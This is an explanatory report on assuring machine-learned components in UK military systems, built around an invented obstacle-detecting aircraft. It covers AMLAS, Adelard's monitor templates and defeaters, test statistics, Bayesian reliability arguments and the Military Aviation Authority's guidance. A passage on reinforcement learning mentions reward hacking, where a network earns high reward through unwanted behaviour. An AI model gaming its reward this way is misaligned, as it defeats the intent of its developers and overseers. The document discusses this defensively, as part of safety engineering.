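In 2021 the deployment stage centred on logging the model's likely errors and designing the system to tolerate them. The 2025 version starts from a log of assumptions about the hardware, the software and the inputs the model will encounter, and gives more attention to monitoring. Monitoring during operation lets the system switch to another component or mode if the model performs badly. Longer-term monitoring, over months, checks whether the safety requirements themselves still suit the way people use the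 system.

Taking the majority result from a series of frames compensates for errors that are scattered at random, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, so an error in one is likely to recur in the next. In one of the 2021 examples, a pedestrian detector has to be 80% accurate but cannot manage this in every frame, so the car uses the majority result. Hawkins and colleagues say that this compensates for a possible error in any single frame, but that argument can fail when errors recur. If the aircraft's network cannot distinguish a white mast from a bright cloud in one frame, it will probably make the same mistake in the next ten. The supplier would need to measure how often errors come in long runs before it relied on a majority.

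### Adelard's templates

Dstl commissioned Adelard's templates for autonomous systems that contain machine learning. Bloomfield and colleagues had in mind a surveillance drone and a vehicle that carries equipment over roads and grass, each with only passive defences such as armour. They call these uses "rather modest" and say this is because the safety of systems based on machine learning is difficult to justify.

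The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. Bloomfield and colleagues, citing 00-56, define this through UK defence policy as meeting the system's safety requirements well enough for the duty holder to sign them off. They then divide the argument into requirements, design and future operation, much like the three-part safety cases common in UK defence. They list 00-55 as evidence that the requirements are complete. A supplier would work through 00-55 in a compliance matrix and explain any departures, as for other standards. The paper's templates follow engineering topics, not the objectives of 00-55, so the supplier has to map one to the other.

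There are five templates, on requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a learned sensor and changes over time. The monitor template has no close equivalent in AMLAS. It describes a simpler system that watches the learned component and takes over when something seems wrong, using three kinds of guard. On the aircraft, they might work as follows:

- An *environment guard* checks that conditions suit the network, using a light meter and a test for blurred pictures.
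- A *health guard* looks for signs that the network is struggling. It might alter a picture slightly several times and check whether the answer changes.
- A *behaviour guard* checks the answers against known limits. A mast that was 40 metres away cannot be 90 metres away a tenth of a second later.

When a guard detects a problem, the aircraft could slow down, hover or return to its starting point. In Adelard's example, the guards and the recovery functions contain no machine learning, so engineers can check them with familiar methods.

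Each guard can miss some failures. A network may give the same wrong answer for every slightly altered picture of an object it has never seen, so Bloomfield and colleagues advise against using this kind of health guard to detect unfamiliar conditions. The guards may also fail together with the network if they all depend on the same camera. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five sensors each have 90% precision and recall (the share of their reports that are right and the share of objects they find), the majority verdict reaches 99.1%. This assumes that the sensors fail independently, but rain or a gap in the training data may affect all of them.

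The other main difference from AMLAS is that the templates have a symbol for a *defeater*, which is a reason why a claim may not hold. A *rebutting* defeater suggests that the claim is false, for example because the aircraft's detector missed a crane in a trial. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to distrust the support for the claim, for example that the test pictures all came from one afternoon. The supplier either answers each defeater with more evidence or weakens the claim.

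Adelard held two workshops in 2020, with people from the Ministry, Dstl and abroad, to collect defeaters for the templates. The tables from these workshops pair each defeater with possible remedies, some more useful than others. If trials do not cover critical situations, a supplier can inject faults based on known incidents. But where there is no validated way to infer a sensor's reliability from test data, the remedies are further research and more sophisticated models.

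Paterson and colleagues criticise Adelard's templates, along with two other proposals, for failing to explain how to link the argument to the work of developing a model. The criticism is fair because, although Bloomfield and colleagues list the kinds of evidence that could support each claim, they deliberately offer a framework rather than a procedure. A team new to safety cases would find AMLAS easier to follow. But AMLAS covers little of the system around the model, and a supplier can fill in all its patterns without recording any reason for doubt. The two are compatible, so a supplier could build the detector's argument with AMLAS and then use Adelard's defeaters to challenge it.

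Adelard has since written about AI for the nuclear industry. The third version of its *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework*, dated 4 March 2026, is on the website of the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the UK's nuclear safety regulator.

### A list of objectives instead of an argument

SCSC-153B lists objectives that an autonomous system should meet, but gives no particular argument to connect them. It sorts the objectives into three levels. For the aircraft, the *computation* level covers the network, its data and the processor. The *autonomy architecture* level covers how the rest of the system copes with the network's mistakes, and the *platform* level covers how the whole aircraft should behave towards people and its surroundings.

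One platform-level objective is "Acceptably safe behaviour for the platform is defined." An architecture-level objective requires the system to tolerate operational inputs that are inconsistent with its training inputs. The aircraft supplier might meet that second objective with the light meter and the test for blurred pictures. Each objective comes with a discussion and examples of how to meet it, but other methods are acceptable. The Safety Critical Systems Club expects a project to provide evidence for every objective, or to argue why it need only cover one superficially.

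A checklist helps find omissions. Someone who has spent months on an argument about images may have forgotten the processor, and would find it on the list. But a supplier can provide evidence for every objective without showing that meeting them all makes the aircraft safe. The document includes a mapping to AMLAS, which makes it practical to check an AMLAS argument against the list.

The working group says its objectives have a stronger basis in theory than in practice and does not yet regard them as "proven through use". It has also begun to vary the recommended techniques with the criticality of the system, and gives two levels for the computation objectives as an illustration. These are in effect assurance levels, though the group designed them for learned software, as EASA did in its concept paper.

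### The detector's argument against the six objectives

With these methods, the supplier could make this top claim about the detector: *the obstacle detector meets the safety requirements allocated to it when the aircraft flies in daylight, without fog, inside the base and at no more than 15 metres per second*. The table divides the claim into six sub-claims, one for each objective of 00-55.

| Objective | Sub-claim | Evidence | Support |
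|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define safety requirements | Missed, late and false reports each have a requirement that comes from a hazard of the aircraft | Hazard analysis, braking calculation, flight tests | Strong for the distances, judgement for whether the list of hazards is complete |
| 2. Keep their intent | The measures, pictures and labels reflect what the requirements are for | Expert review, simulation, checks on a sample of labels | Mostly judgement |
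| 3. Show that the detector meets them | The frozen network meets each requirement on unseen pictures, and again on the aircraft's computer | Results by distance, obstacle and weather | Strong for the conditions tested |
| 4. Deal with other hazardous behaviour | The supplier has looked for dangerous behaviour outside the requirements and controlled what it found | Difficult test pictures, analysis of data failures, trials of the guards | Strong for the known problems, judgement for the unknown ones |
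| 5. Match confidence to risk | The evidence is sufficient for the share of the risk that depends on the detector | Analysis of whether the rangefinder fails independently, record of defeaters and answers | Mostly judgement |
| 6. Address adaptive behaviour | The weights cannot change in service without a new verification | Version records, a check of the stored weights at every start | Strong |

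Objective 6 is the easiest, since the supplier has frozen the network and a few lines of conventional code can confirm that the weights are the approved ones. The evidence for Objective 3 is also objective, because two engineers who run the same network on the same pictures will get the same results, even if they disagree about whether there are enough pictures.

Objective 2 is harder because the evidence is largely people's opinions. If the labellers ignored thin branches, the test labels would contain the same mistake as the training labels, and the network would pass despite missing those branches. The supplier should include at least one source of evidence that does not depend on the labels, such as a flight trial among real trees.

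For Objective 4, AMLAS requires a safety analysis of the model's outputs, much as JSP 936 does. Adelard's defeaters are another way to search for failures, but neither method can show that the search is complete. If the verifiers find that the detector misses cranes painted in red and white stripes, they can add pictures and test again, but they still don't know what else it misses. The guards and the rangefinder matter most here because they can protect against failures that nobody has identified.

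AMLAS is of limited help with Objective 5. Hawkins and colleagues say the verifiers' independence should be in proportion to how critical the model is, but they give no rule for how much evidence a given risk requires.

A supplier who used IEC 61508 for the autopilot could use this argument in the safety case to fill the Military Delta for the network. This use would be fairly new. Paterson and colleagues report applications of AMLAS to medicine, cars and aerospace, including a complete argument covering missed fires and false alarms in a wildfire alert system. For defence, they cite guidance from Dstl but no safety case for military equipment. Bloomfield and colleagues had not yet applied their templates to a specific vehicle when they published them.

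### Software that learns by trial and error

AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service, as with the obstacle detector. If the supplier wanted a network to steer around obstacles as well as detect them, it might use reinforcement learning. The network would try out manoeuvres in a simulator and receive a numerical reward for good ones, so there would be no fixed set of labelled pictures to check.

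*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning under the name AMLAS-RL. The data stage changes most. Instead of three data sets, the team produces separate plans for training, internal testing and verification. The four data properties now apply mainly to the simulator. To be accurate, for example, it has to reproduce how the real vehicle moves. The team also has to check for *reward hacking*, in which a network earns a high reward through behaviour that nobody wanted. A delivery vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could endanger its load.

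Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, without hitting an obstacle or spending too long in unsafe zones.

| | Required | Developers' tests | Verifiers' random tests | Starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
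| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The developers ran 1,000 trials and the verifiers 500, all with random starting positions, and the vehicle passed. The verifiers then ran 250 trials that began 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, and the vehicle missed two of its three requirements. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the team should go back to the data stage. This shows why verifiers should choose difficult cases, since another thousand random trials might have shown nothing wrong.

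The vehicle's earlier passes are weaker evidence than they appear. The requirement limits the time spent in unsafe zones on every mission, but the reported times are averages, and an average of 16 steps could include many missions of more than 20. The vehicle also met the requirement for reaching the goal by only a tiny margin. A vehicle with a true success rate of only 58% would score 60.2% or better in about one of every 12 batches of 1,000 trials.

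Imrie and colleagues also checked the vehicle with a mathematical model, and an error in their paper shows how easily a formal requirement can go wrong. The printed formulas swap the codes for "collided" and "reached the goal", so they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. This is probably a misprint, because the reported results make sense only with the codes swapped back. But a proof of the requirement as printed would have proved the wrong property, which is the problem Jones and Thomas described in conventional software.

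### Models that someone else trained

Few suppliers train a large vision network from scratch. In the stop-sign example, the developers consider starting with weights from an autonomous truck's perception system and training them further on their own images. They believe the two vehicles encounter similar enough scenes, and they record this reason in the development log.

The log may not be enough to support this decision. The data claims in AMLAS concern the sets that the team itself uses to develop, test and verify the model, but some of the network's behaviour may come from the truck's pictures. If the supplier of the aircraft can't obtain the original pictures, it can't check them for bad labels or deliberate tampering. It also can't be sure that verification pictures taken from the internet are new to the network, because the original developers may have used the same ones. Taking new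 pictures at the air base would solve the second problem but not the first.

Generative models are further from what AMLAS covers. Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with conventional models, such as image classifiers, and not with large language models. Suppose the supplier replaced the obstacle detector with a model that describes the view in words. Before the engineers could count missed cranes, they would have to decide whether "building work ahead" counts as reporting one. They could avoid this by limiting the model to two answers, "stop" and "continue", and then test it much like the original detector. They would still have little evidence for the claims about its training data unless the company that trained it shared its records.

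## How much evidence a learned component needs

The supplier of the obstacle detector can build a sound argument with AMLAS and still not know whether to test the network on 300 obstacles or 30,000. The answer depends on how often the aircraft meets an obstacle, how many collisions the Ministry will tolerate and what else would prevent one. (The aircraft's figures are again invented.)

### From a collision limit to a miss rate

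Suppose the limit is one collision per 100,000 flight hours. If the aircraft meets an obstacle on its flight path once every ten hours, it meets 10,000 in that time, so its equipment as a whole may miss at most 1 obstacle in 10,000.

A separate monitor, such as one that uses the laser rangefinder, lowers the reliability the detector needs. Without the monitor, the detector can miss no more than 1 obstacle in 10,000. If the monitor misses 1 in 100, the detector can also miss 1 in 100, because the two will miss the same obstacle about once in 10,000 encounters.

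This multiplication assumes that the monitor finds obstacles the detector misses as often as it finds any others. Both might miss a thin, wet cable. If the monitor misses 1 in 5 of the obstacles that the detector misses, the aircraft hits 1 obstacle in 500, or 20 per 100,000 hours. For this reason, *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) describes dividing a target between two channels as an open problem.

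An aircraft can hit something in many ways, so engineers usually draw a *fault tree*. It starts from the accident and works down through combinations of failures to single faults, such as an undetected crane or a jammed rotor. They give each fault a probability, calculate the probability of the accident and change the design or the targets until the result is tolerable.

### Where the figure of 300 comes from

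Let one trial be one approach to an obstacle, which the detector either reports in time or misses. If its true chance of a miss is *p* and the trials are independent, it passes one trial with probability 1 − *p* and *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The supplier wants a test that a detector with a miss rate of *p* or worse would pass at most 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3, and when *p* is small the denominator is about −*p*, so the supplier needs about 3/*p* trials without a miss.

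| | Tolerable miss rate | Failure-free trials | Flight hours to meet that many obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the monitor | 1 in 100 | About 300 | 3,000 |
| Without the monitor | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 300,000 |

One aircraft would have to fly continuously for 34 years to reach 300,000 hours. The supplier can save time by deliberately flying at obstacles, as long as these staged approaches resemble those in service.

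For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6. The hard-wired backup at the Sizewell B nuclear power station had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, which takes about 46,000 tests to demonstrate by this rule. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, put the requirement at between 10,000 and 100,000 tests.

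Passing at 95% confidence means that a detector right at the limit would pass one such test in 20, not that the detector that passed has a 95% chance of being good enough. A supplier that tests 20 networks right at the limit should expect one to pass, so the assessor needs to know about the other 19.

A good detector can also fail the test. One that misses 1 obstacle in 200, half the tolerable rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a miss. Even a detector that misses 1 in 1,000 has only a 74% chance. The supplier can instead plan a test of about 470 trials that allows one miss, but it must choose this option before testing starts. Passing would not satisfy the MAA on its own, because the MAA does not accept testing as a replacement for development assurance.

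### When 300 trials are worth ten

Suppose the supplier flies 30 approaches to the same crane on each of ten days, and the light each day determines whether the detector sees the crane. All 30 results from one day will be the same, so the 300 trials provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones. Ten independent successes only rule out a miss rate above about 26%. 300 consecutive video frames provide even less evidence, because a camera running at ten frames a second records them all in half a minute.

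Salako and Zhao modelled tests in which each result can depend on the one before. In the extreme case, every result repeats the first, so software that fails on 1 demand in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length.

They also considered an assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that successes and failures cluster. As failure-free tests accumulate, the worst-case confidence that the assessor can justify rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. After a long enough run, clustering explains the lack of failures better than good software does. This result is deliberately pessimistic, because it assumes that any clustering is total, but it shows that more of the same tests may not help. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues had reported a belief that dependence has a negligible effect when failures are rare, and asked for further studies.

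The supplier can reduce the problem by spreading the approaches over many days, sites and obstacles. If approaches on the same day or to the same obstacle tend to turn out alike, it can count days or obstacles instead of individual approaches. It should also check how it scores the trials. If the scorer's map leaves out a cable, a failure to detect that cable will count as a success.

### Finding faults and estimating a rate

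The trials also have to resemble real use. Engineers describe that use with an *operational profile*, which states how often each kind of input occurs. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) gives the usual condition that random tests should come from the intended profile to support conclusions about reliability.

Suppose the detector misses 0.1% of obstacles in dry weather and 5% in drizzle. At a base where 10% of encounters happen in drizzle, it misses 0.59% overall and meets the 1-in-100 target. At a base where 30% do, the same network misses 1.57% and fails. Engineers call this kind of change in operating conditions *distribution shift*.

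A test designed to find faults departs from the operational profile on purpose. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, compares this kind of testing to driving practice, where an instructor repeats the difficult manoeuvres, and testing on the profile to a driving examination. The number of faults found is a poor guide to how often the software fails. In a study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of these would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

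The difficult pictures that AMLAS verifiers choose can still contribute to an estimate if the supplier weights the results to match how often each condition occurs in real use. If drizzle makes up half of the tests but a tenth of real encounters, each drizzle result gets a weight of 0.2 and each dry result a weight of 1.8. This works only if the supplier knows the real shares. Burton (2022) argues in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that nobody can fully describe the distribution of inputs for a system as complex as a self-driving car, so every measured failure rate is an approximation. Burton therefore wants suppliers to add evidence about the model's specific weaknesses and about how well the rest of the system catches its errors.

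### A failure rate built from cells

A network that classifies one picture correctly may fail on an almost identical one, and an ordinary test would not reveal this. A Dstl-supported project on underwater vehicles developed a *reliability assessment model* that also tests the surroundings of each picture. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* describes the method, which has four steps:

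1. *Divide the possible inputs into small cells.* The researchers measure the shortest distance between two examples with different labels and make each cell smaller than that, so that every input in a cell should have the same right answer.
2. *Estimate how often each cell occurs in use.* They place a small bump of probability at each collected example and add up the bumps.
3. *Estimate how often the network fails in each cell.* They generate random inputs in the cell and count the wrong answers. The right answer comes from the labelled examples there. If a cell has none, they use the network's own majority answer. If its examples have conflicting labels, they assume that the network always fails there.
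4. *Combine the estimates.* They multiply each cell's failure probability by its share of use and add the results. They also combine the uncertainties of both estimates to get an upper bound.

With only three cells, the arithmetic might look like this:

| | Share of use | Failure probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell A | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Cell B | 25% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Cell C | 5% | 10% | 0.50% |
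| Total | 100% | | 0.62% |

Most of the risk comes from the rarest cell. A plain average of the three failure probabilities, which ignores use, would be 3.4%.

The researchers first tried the method on a network that sorted points in a square into two classes. Using 62,500 cells, they estimated a failure probability of 0.489%, with a 97.5% upper bound of 0.490%. The network had misclassified 1.8% of ordinary test points, and the researchers attribute the lower figures to its robustness. But if the test points reflect how the network will be used, as the method assumes its own data do, their error rate estimates the same quantity and is almost four times as high. A small test set might explain some of the gap. Empty cells might too, because if the network is wrong throughout an empty cell, its majority answer is also wrong and the method records no failures there.

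The upper bound is doubtful too. The formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, but the printed bound adds 1.96 times the figure in the variance column. Either the column is mislabelled or the bound should be about 0.88%.

### The underwater vehicle

Pictures have too many possible cells to test every cell. In the main case study, each picture contained 196,608 numbers. The researchers used a second neural network to compress each picture to eight numbers, estimated the profile from those, and tested only a random sample of cells.

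The vehicle, a simulated BlueROV2 with a stereo camera, had to follow a route, inspect underwater equipment from a safe distance and dock by itself. It had to recognise six objects: its docking cage, a floating ball, a pipe, an oil barrel, a gas canister and a gas tank. The researchers collected training pictures in a large simulated pool and ran the missions in a simulated copy of their laboratory's wave tank, adding random noise so that no two missions were the same. A fault tree linked misclassifying an object to failing to keep a safe distance.

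The researchers wanted to base the vehicle's safety target on the record of human divers and remote operators, but warned that such records might be lacking. Their study therefore shows a way to estimate reliability, but does not establish that the vehicle was reliable enough.

The researchers compared a normally trained network with one trained on pictures altered to fool it (adversarial training). Adversarial training reduced mean average precision on test pictures from 0.917 to 0.854, and average precision for the docking cage from 0.911 to 0.715. Their assessment method still gave the adversarially trained network a lower failure probability, because that network coped better with small changes to a picture. The lower failure probability may not make it a better network for a vehicle that has to find its dock.

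A second study used a real ground robot and five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training reduced mean average precision from 0.988 to 0.801, and the researchers concluded that losing too much accuracy can harm reliability.

The method makes seven assumptions, any of which could fail for the aircraft:

| Assumption | How it could fail for the obstacle detector |
|---|---|
| Inputs with different right answers are a minimum distance apart, and the data show how far | A cable one pixel wide separates "obstacle" from "clear sky" |
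| The data reflect use | The supplier collected extra pictures of rare obstacles |
| All inputs in a cell have the same right answer | A mast disappears into haze partway across a cell |
| The network does better than guessing in every cell | It misses every crane with red and white stripes |
| All inputs in a cell are equally likely | Real changes in light follow patterns |
| The estimates for different cells are independent | One gap in the training data affects many cells |
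| For pictures, the choice of cells is the main source of uncertainty | The eight numbers leave out thin cables |

The researchers admit that the assumption about guessing is strong if the network performs very badly in some regions, and that independence between cells is hard to justify. They doubt that any equally rigorous method makes weaker assumptions. They also assessed only classification, leaving location, timing and tracking for later. By that measure, a detector that recognised a crane at 10 metres would be correct, even though the aircraft needs 30 metres to stop.

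Later work has extended parts of this approach. *DeepSample* (2024) covers how to sample tests to estimate a network's accuracy in use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a language model's reliability as the probability that it completes a stated number of tasks from a given profile without failure.

Zhao, who also worked on the cell method, finds language models harder to assess than image classifiers. One task may take several messages, a small change of wording can alter the answer, and the people or models that judge the answers make mistakes. An update to the service can also make old evidence irrelevant, so Zhao wants each claim to specify the version and conditions for which it holds. In November 2026 Zhao still described validating a complete method as future research.

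### Evidence from before the test

The 3/*p* rule leaves out everything the assessor knew before the trials, such as how carefully the supplier chose its pictures. *Bayesian inference* can include it. The assessor starts with a *prior*, which gives a probability to every possible miss rate, and updates it as results arrive. Few assessors can justify a complete prior, and an invented one can make the result too optimistic.

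*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks only for the part that the assessor can defend. For example, the assessor might be 70% confident that the detector misses no more than 1 obstacle in 1,000. The method then finds the prior that fits this statement and gives the worst result. It places the 70% at exactly 1 in 1,000 and the other 30% just above the 1-in-100 limit, where an unacceptable detector has the best chance of passing. After *n* trials without a miss, the confidence that the detector meets the limit is at least:

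0.7 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.7 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.3 × 0.99ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after 232 trials. The starting confidence makes a large difference:

| Confidence in 1 in 1,000 before testing | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 70% | 232 |
| 90% | 83 |

At 90%, most of the case rests on whatever convinced the assessor beforehand. Zhao and colleagues propose deriving the starting confidence from how the supplier built and verified the network. They attribute its errors to three sources: ambiguous data, an unsuitable type of network and imperfect training. The supplier can in principle eliminate the last two, but no amount of training can remove the ambiguity in a picture that people label differently.

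They do not show how to derive a figure like 70% from a development log, and there is little experience to go on. In Salako and Zhao's example, an assessor is 90% confident in a failure rate partly because the developers had to meet a safety integrity level. It is an old problem that nobody knows how reliably developing to such a level achieves the rate.

The conservative method requires more testing when the assessor knows very little. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers how many tests would justify 99% confidence that software will handle its next 46 demands. A uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, requires 4,602 tests without a failure. The requirement rises to 46,861 if the assessor keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three broad ranges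 of failure probability and assumes the worst within each range. The smaller figure depends on details of the prior that no evidence supports.

After one failure, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. Both follow a 1997 rule that the assessor keeps counting the failure and assumes the repair changed nothing. That caution suits a retrained network, which may detect the crane it missed but start missing masts. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that the partial prior strongly influences claims of very high reliability and more work is needed on when assessors can justify one.

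### Enemies, scarce data and simulators

Trials at a peacetime air base provide evidence only about performance in those conditions. Suppose the detector cannot detect masts wrapped in grey netting, but would normally meet one only once in 100,000 encounters. This weakness hardly affects its average performance. But an enemy who discovers it can hang netting across the approach, and the aircraft may then meet it on every flight. More peacetime trials would not show how likely this is. Zhao leaves attacks to a separate security argument.

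The Ministry of Defence requires AI assurance to cover reasonably expected situations in which the system leaves its operational design domain, including those an enemy causes. The project also has to consider whether the system should stop safely or keep operating when it fails. For the aircraft, evidence that the rangefinder detects netting would be more useful than data from another thousand approaches to bare masts.

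Data from war are also scarce. To claim a miss rate below 1 in 100 in the smoke of burning fuel, the supplier needs about 300 independent approaches through such smoke, and by the time it has them, the enemy may be using something else. In JSP 936, the Ministry asks projects to plan for sparse or missing data and to monitor whether the system is still in its intended conditions. Where conditions change quickly, the people who own the risk have to understand the uncertainty and communicate it to everyone involved in the operation.

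A simulator can produce thousands of approaches through smoke, but these only show how the detector performs in simulated smoke. Suppose the simulator leaves out a kind of glare that occurs in 2% of real encounters, and the detector misses half of the obstacles in those encounters. Those misses alone would use up the whole 1-in-100 allowance, and a million perfect simulated runs would not reveal them. The underwater researchers accept simulation only if the developers can justify its realism, cover enough scenarios and check it with some real tests. The supplier could fly a sample of the simulated approaches for real and compare each result with its simulated counterpart.

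Zhao and colleagues describe another option, which is to put a system into use before there is enough evidence, under restrictions that the operator relaxes as confidence grows. The aircraft might first fly only over empty ground. This protects people while evidence accumulates, but these flights provide little evidence of how the aircraft will handle the cranes and masts on its later routes.

### As good as what it replaces

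Someone still has to choose the collision limit. Where AI replaces or supplements an existing approach, the Ministry requires the project to consider the existing performance targets. If those targets are still acceptable, the project may aim for performance that is *globally at least equivalent* (GALE). This principle comes from French railway law, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. The Ministry also lets the project argue that the specific risk from the AI is no greater than the risk from the technology or human decision-making it replaces.

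This gives the supplier a target where no standard provides one, and it avoids demanding perfection from a network that would replace tired pilots. But it requires a reliable record of the old system. Suppose remote pilots had two collisions in 200,000 flight hours. Their average is one per 100,000 hours, but with so few collisions the true rate could plausibly be from 0.12 to 3.6. The pilots may also have stayed on the ground in weather that the new aircraft will fly in, so the supplier would have to compare the pilots and the network under the same conditions.

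Equivalence is "global" because it compares total risk, so it can hold even if the risk shifts from one group to another. The new aircraft might hit fewer masts but more people. Its errors may also be less independent than those of human pilots, because 50 aircraft with the same network all have the same blind spot. Studies of self-driving cars have considered targets ranging from as safe as an average human driver to 100 times safer, and statistics cannot determine which target is appropriate.

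Matching the old system also does not show that the risk is ALARP. If a cheap second rangefinder would halve collisions, the supplier would probably have to fit it even if the aircraft already matched the pilots.

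## What the military air regulator accepts

A supplier that wants to put its obstacle detector on a military aircraft must convince both the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) and the person who accepts the risk. The MAA has no standard for machine-learned software. It agrees what evidence is needed project by project, and its main advice is to design the aircraft to depend less on the learned software.

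### Where 00-55 and 00-56 fit

The Military Aviation Authority (MAA), in its October 2025 notice on AI, lists both standards among the frameworks that still apply to learned software. The list also includes DO-178C, two cyber security standards, the MAA's certification manual and Defence Standard 00-970, which contains the UK's default airworthiness requirements for military aircraft. If an aircraft needs a type certificate, the MAA's confirmation that a design meets the airworthiness requirements, the supplier must therefore address the software requirements in 00-970 as well as meet 00-55 and 00-56. In 2015, the MAA named only DO-178C as an acceptable means of complying with those software requirements.

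The MAA treats AI as "conceptually the same as any other systems development approach". The supplier has to assure the result to the required level, with enough evidence of the right kinds. But the MAA does not rank the frameworks on its list, so a supplier whose network cannot meet DO-178C, but who has a persuasive safety case, has to ask the MAA what it will accept.

### The promised standards

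The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) first answered that question in February 2024, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems*. The MAA promised aviation standards for AI "in due course" and told suppliers to rely on its existing principles until then. The October 2025 notice replaced the 2024 notice.

| | February 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Safety-critical systems with a direct influence on flight path, propulsion or safety features | Safety-related systems with an influence on any of these |
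| New material | A "comprehensive suite" of standards and benchmarks | Additional guidance "as needed" |
| Aids for learned software | None named | AMLAS, EASA's guidance, the Safety Critical Systems Club's objectives and the standard that EUROCAE and SAE are drafting |
| Design advice | Fail-safe modes | Fixed models, conventional monitors and less critical roles |
| If no standard fits | A safety case supported by trials, testing and evaluation | A safety case supported by trials, testing, analysis and monitoring in service |

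The later notice omits the promise of standards, and the interim arrangement has become the position of the Military Aviation Authority (MAA). The MAA's web page *MAA regulatory notices (RN)* (2014), last updated in August 2026, lists no newer notice on AI.

The MAA's 2025 notice explains the problem better than its 2024 notice. In 2024 the MAA called AI "inherently non-deterministic", which is wrong for a frozen network that always gives the same output for the same image. In 2025 it pointed instead to low-level requirements and their verification, the part of DO-178C that trained networks do not fit.

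Both notices are guidance, as the MAA describes its notices as administrative and says they "do not constitute Regulatory requirements". The binding rules are in its regulatory articles, such as RA 5810 on type certificates and RA 5820 on design changes, both collected in the Military Aviation Authority's *5000 Series* (2026). A supplier that ignores the advice to use a fixed model breaks no regulation, but it still has to persuade the MAA. A supplier also cannot use the notice to avoid a binding requirement.

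### How a review item settles the evidence

For a certified aircraft, the MAA asks the applicant to raise a *Military Certification Review Item*. The applicant is normally the Ministry official responsible for the airworthiness of that type of aircraft. According to Issue 3 of the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Military Air System Certification (MMAC)*, the item records why a requirement is under review, how the applicant will address it and what the two sides finally agree. The applicant adds new evidence in new sections instead of rewriting the old ones, which preserves the history of the discussion. (The Military Aviation Authority replaced Issue 3 with Issue 4 in May 2024.)

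Suppose a crewed helicopter carries the obstacle detector to warn its pilot about masts and cables. A review item could lead to a *special condition*, an extra requirement for something the existing ones do not cover, such as how the test pictures must represent the places where the helicopter flies. It could also lead to a finding of *equivalent level of safety*, which means the detector does not meet an existing requirement, such as tracing, but other measures make up for it. If one of those measures is a ban on low flying in fog, the aviation duty holder must accept it too, because the airworthiness official does not control how crews fly.

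The MAA looks more closely at evidence that is novel, complex or critical to safety. Its manual also calls for an initial agreement on the airworthiness requirements before the Ministry approves the full business case. Any disagreement about the evidence a network needs should therefore come up before the Ministry commits to the aircraft.

This procedure suits a technology without a settled standard, because the two sides can agree on evidence that suits the function. But the next supplier cannot tell from an agreement on one helicopter what to prepare. The negotiations that 00-56 relied on in 2007 had the same weakness. The MAA expects special conditions to become ordinary requirements as a technology matures. Its chapter on novel technologies in Issue 3 covered 3D-printed parts and multicore processors, but not AI.

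There is a similar review item for air traffic equipment, where the MAA expects AI to act as a virtual "co-controller" that helps detect and resolve conflicts between aircraft.

### What the MAA advises suppliers to build

The Military Aviation Authority recommends that early projects use the most appropriate training method, such as supervised learning on large, high-quality data sets. The model should then stay fixed during integration and use, within a defined operational design domain. The supplier can therefore test the same weights that will be used in flight.

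Suppliers also have to explain how they will show that the software does what its users need. The MAA suggests combining hazard analysis with performance and data requirements, a suitable training method, and verification. This is close to the argument that AMLAS produces.

The MAA wants the safety case to include the uncertainty in any estimate of risk. If the supplier of the obstacle detector claims one miss in 100 from 300 trials, it should also explain how much the result depends on those trials being independent and typical of real flights.

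Above all, the MAA wants designs that make the learned part less critical. It says it cannot yet prescribe how to resolve the problems of low-level requirements and verification "without architectural mitigation". In practice, other equipment should keep people safe when the network is wrong. A supplier could use the detector to warn a pilot who can already see the mast, or add a monitor built by conventional methods.

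### When no standard fits

The 2025 notice lets a project argue from the MAA's basic regulatory principles in the aircraft's safety case if the software cannot comply, either because no suitable AI standard exists or because the AI is too unpredictable. The project has to support that argument with trials, tests and analysis, and keep looking for counter-evidence once the aircraft is in service.

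In the same paragraph, however, the MAA says that nobody can test a network in every foreseeable condition, and that testing does not replace "appropriate development assurance". The project must also acknowledge that the network may behave anomalously, and mitigate the effects. A supplier can therefore proceed without a standard, but cannot rely on flight trials alone. The notice does not specify how much development evidence is appropriate when no standard fits, so the applicant and the MAA must also settle that.

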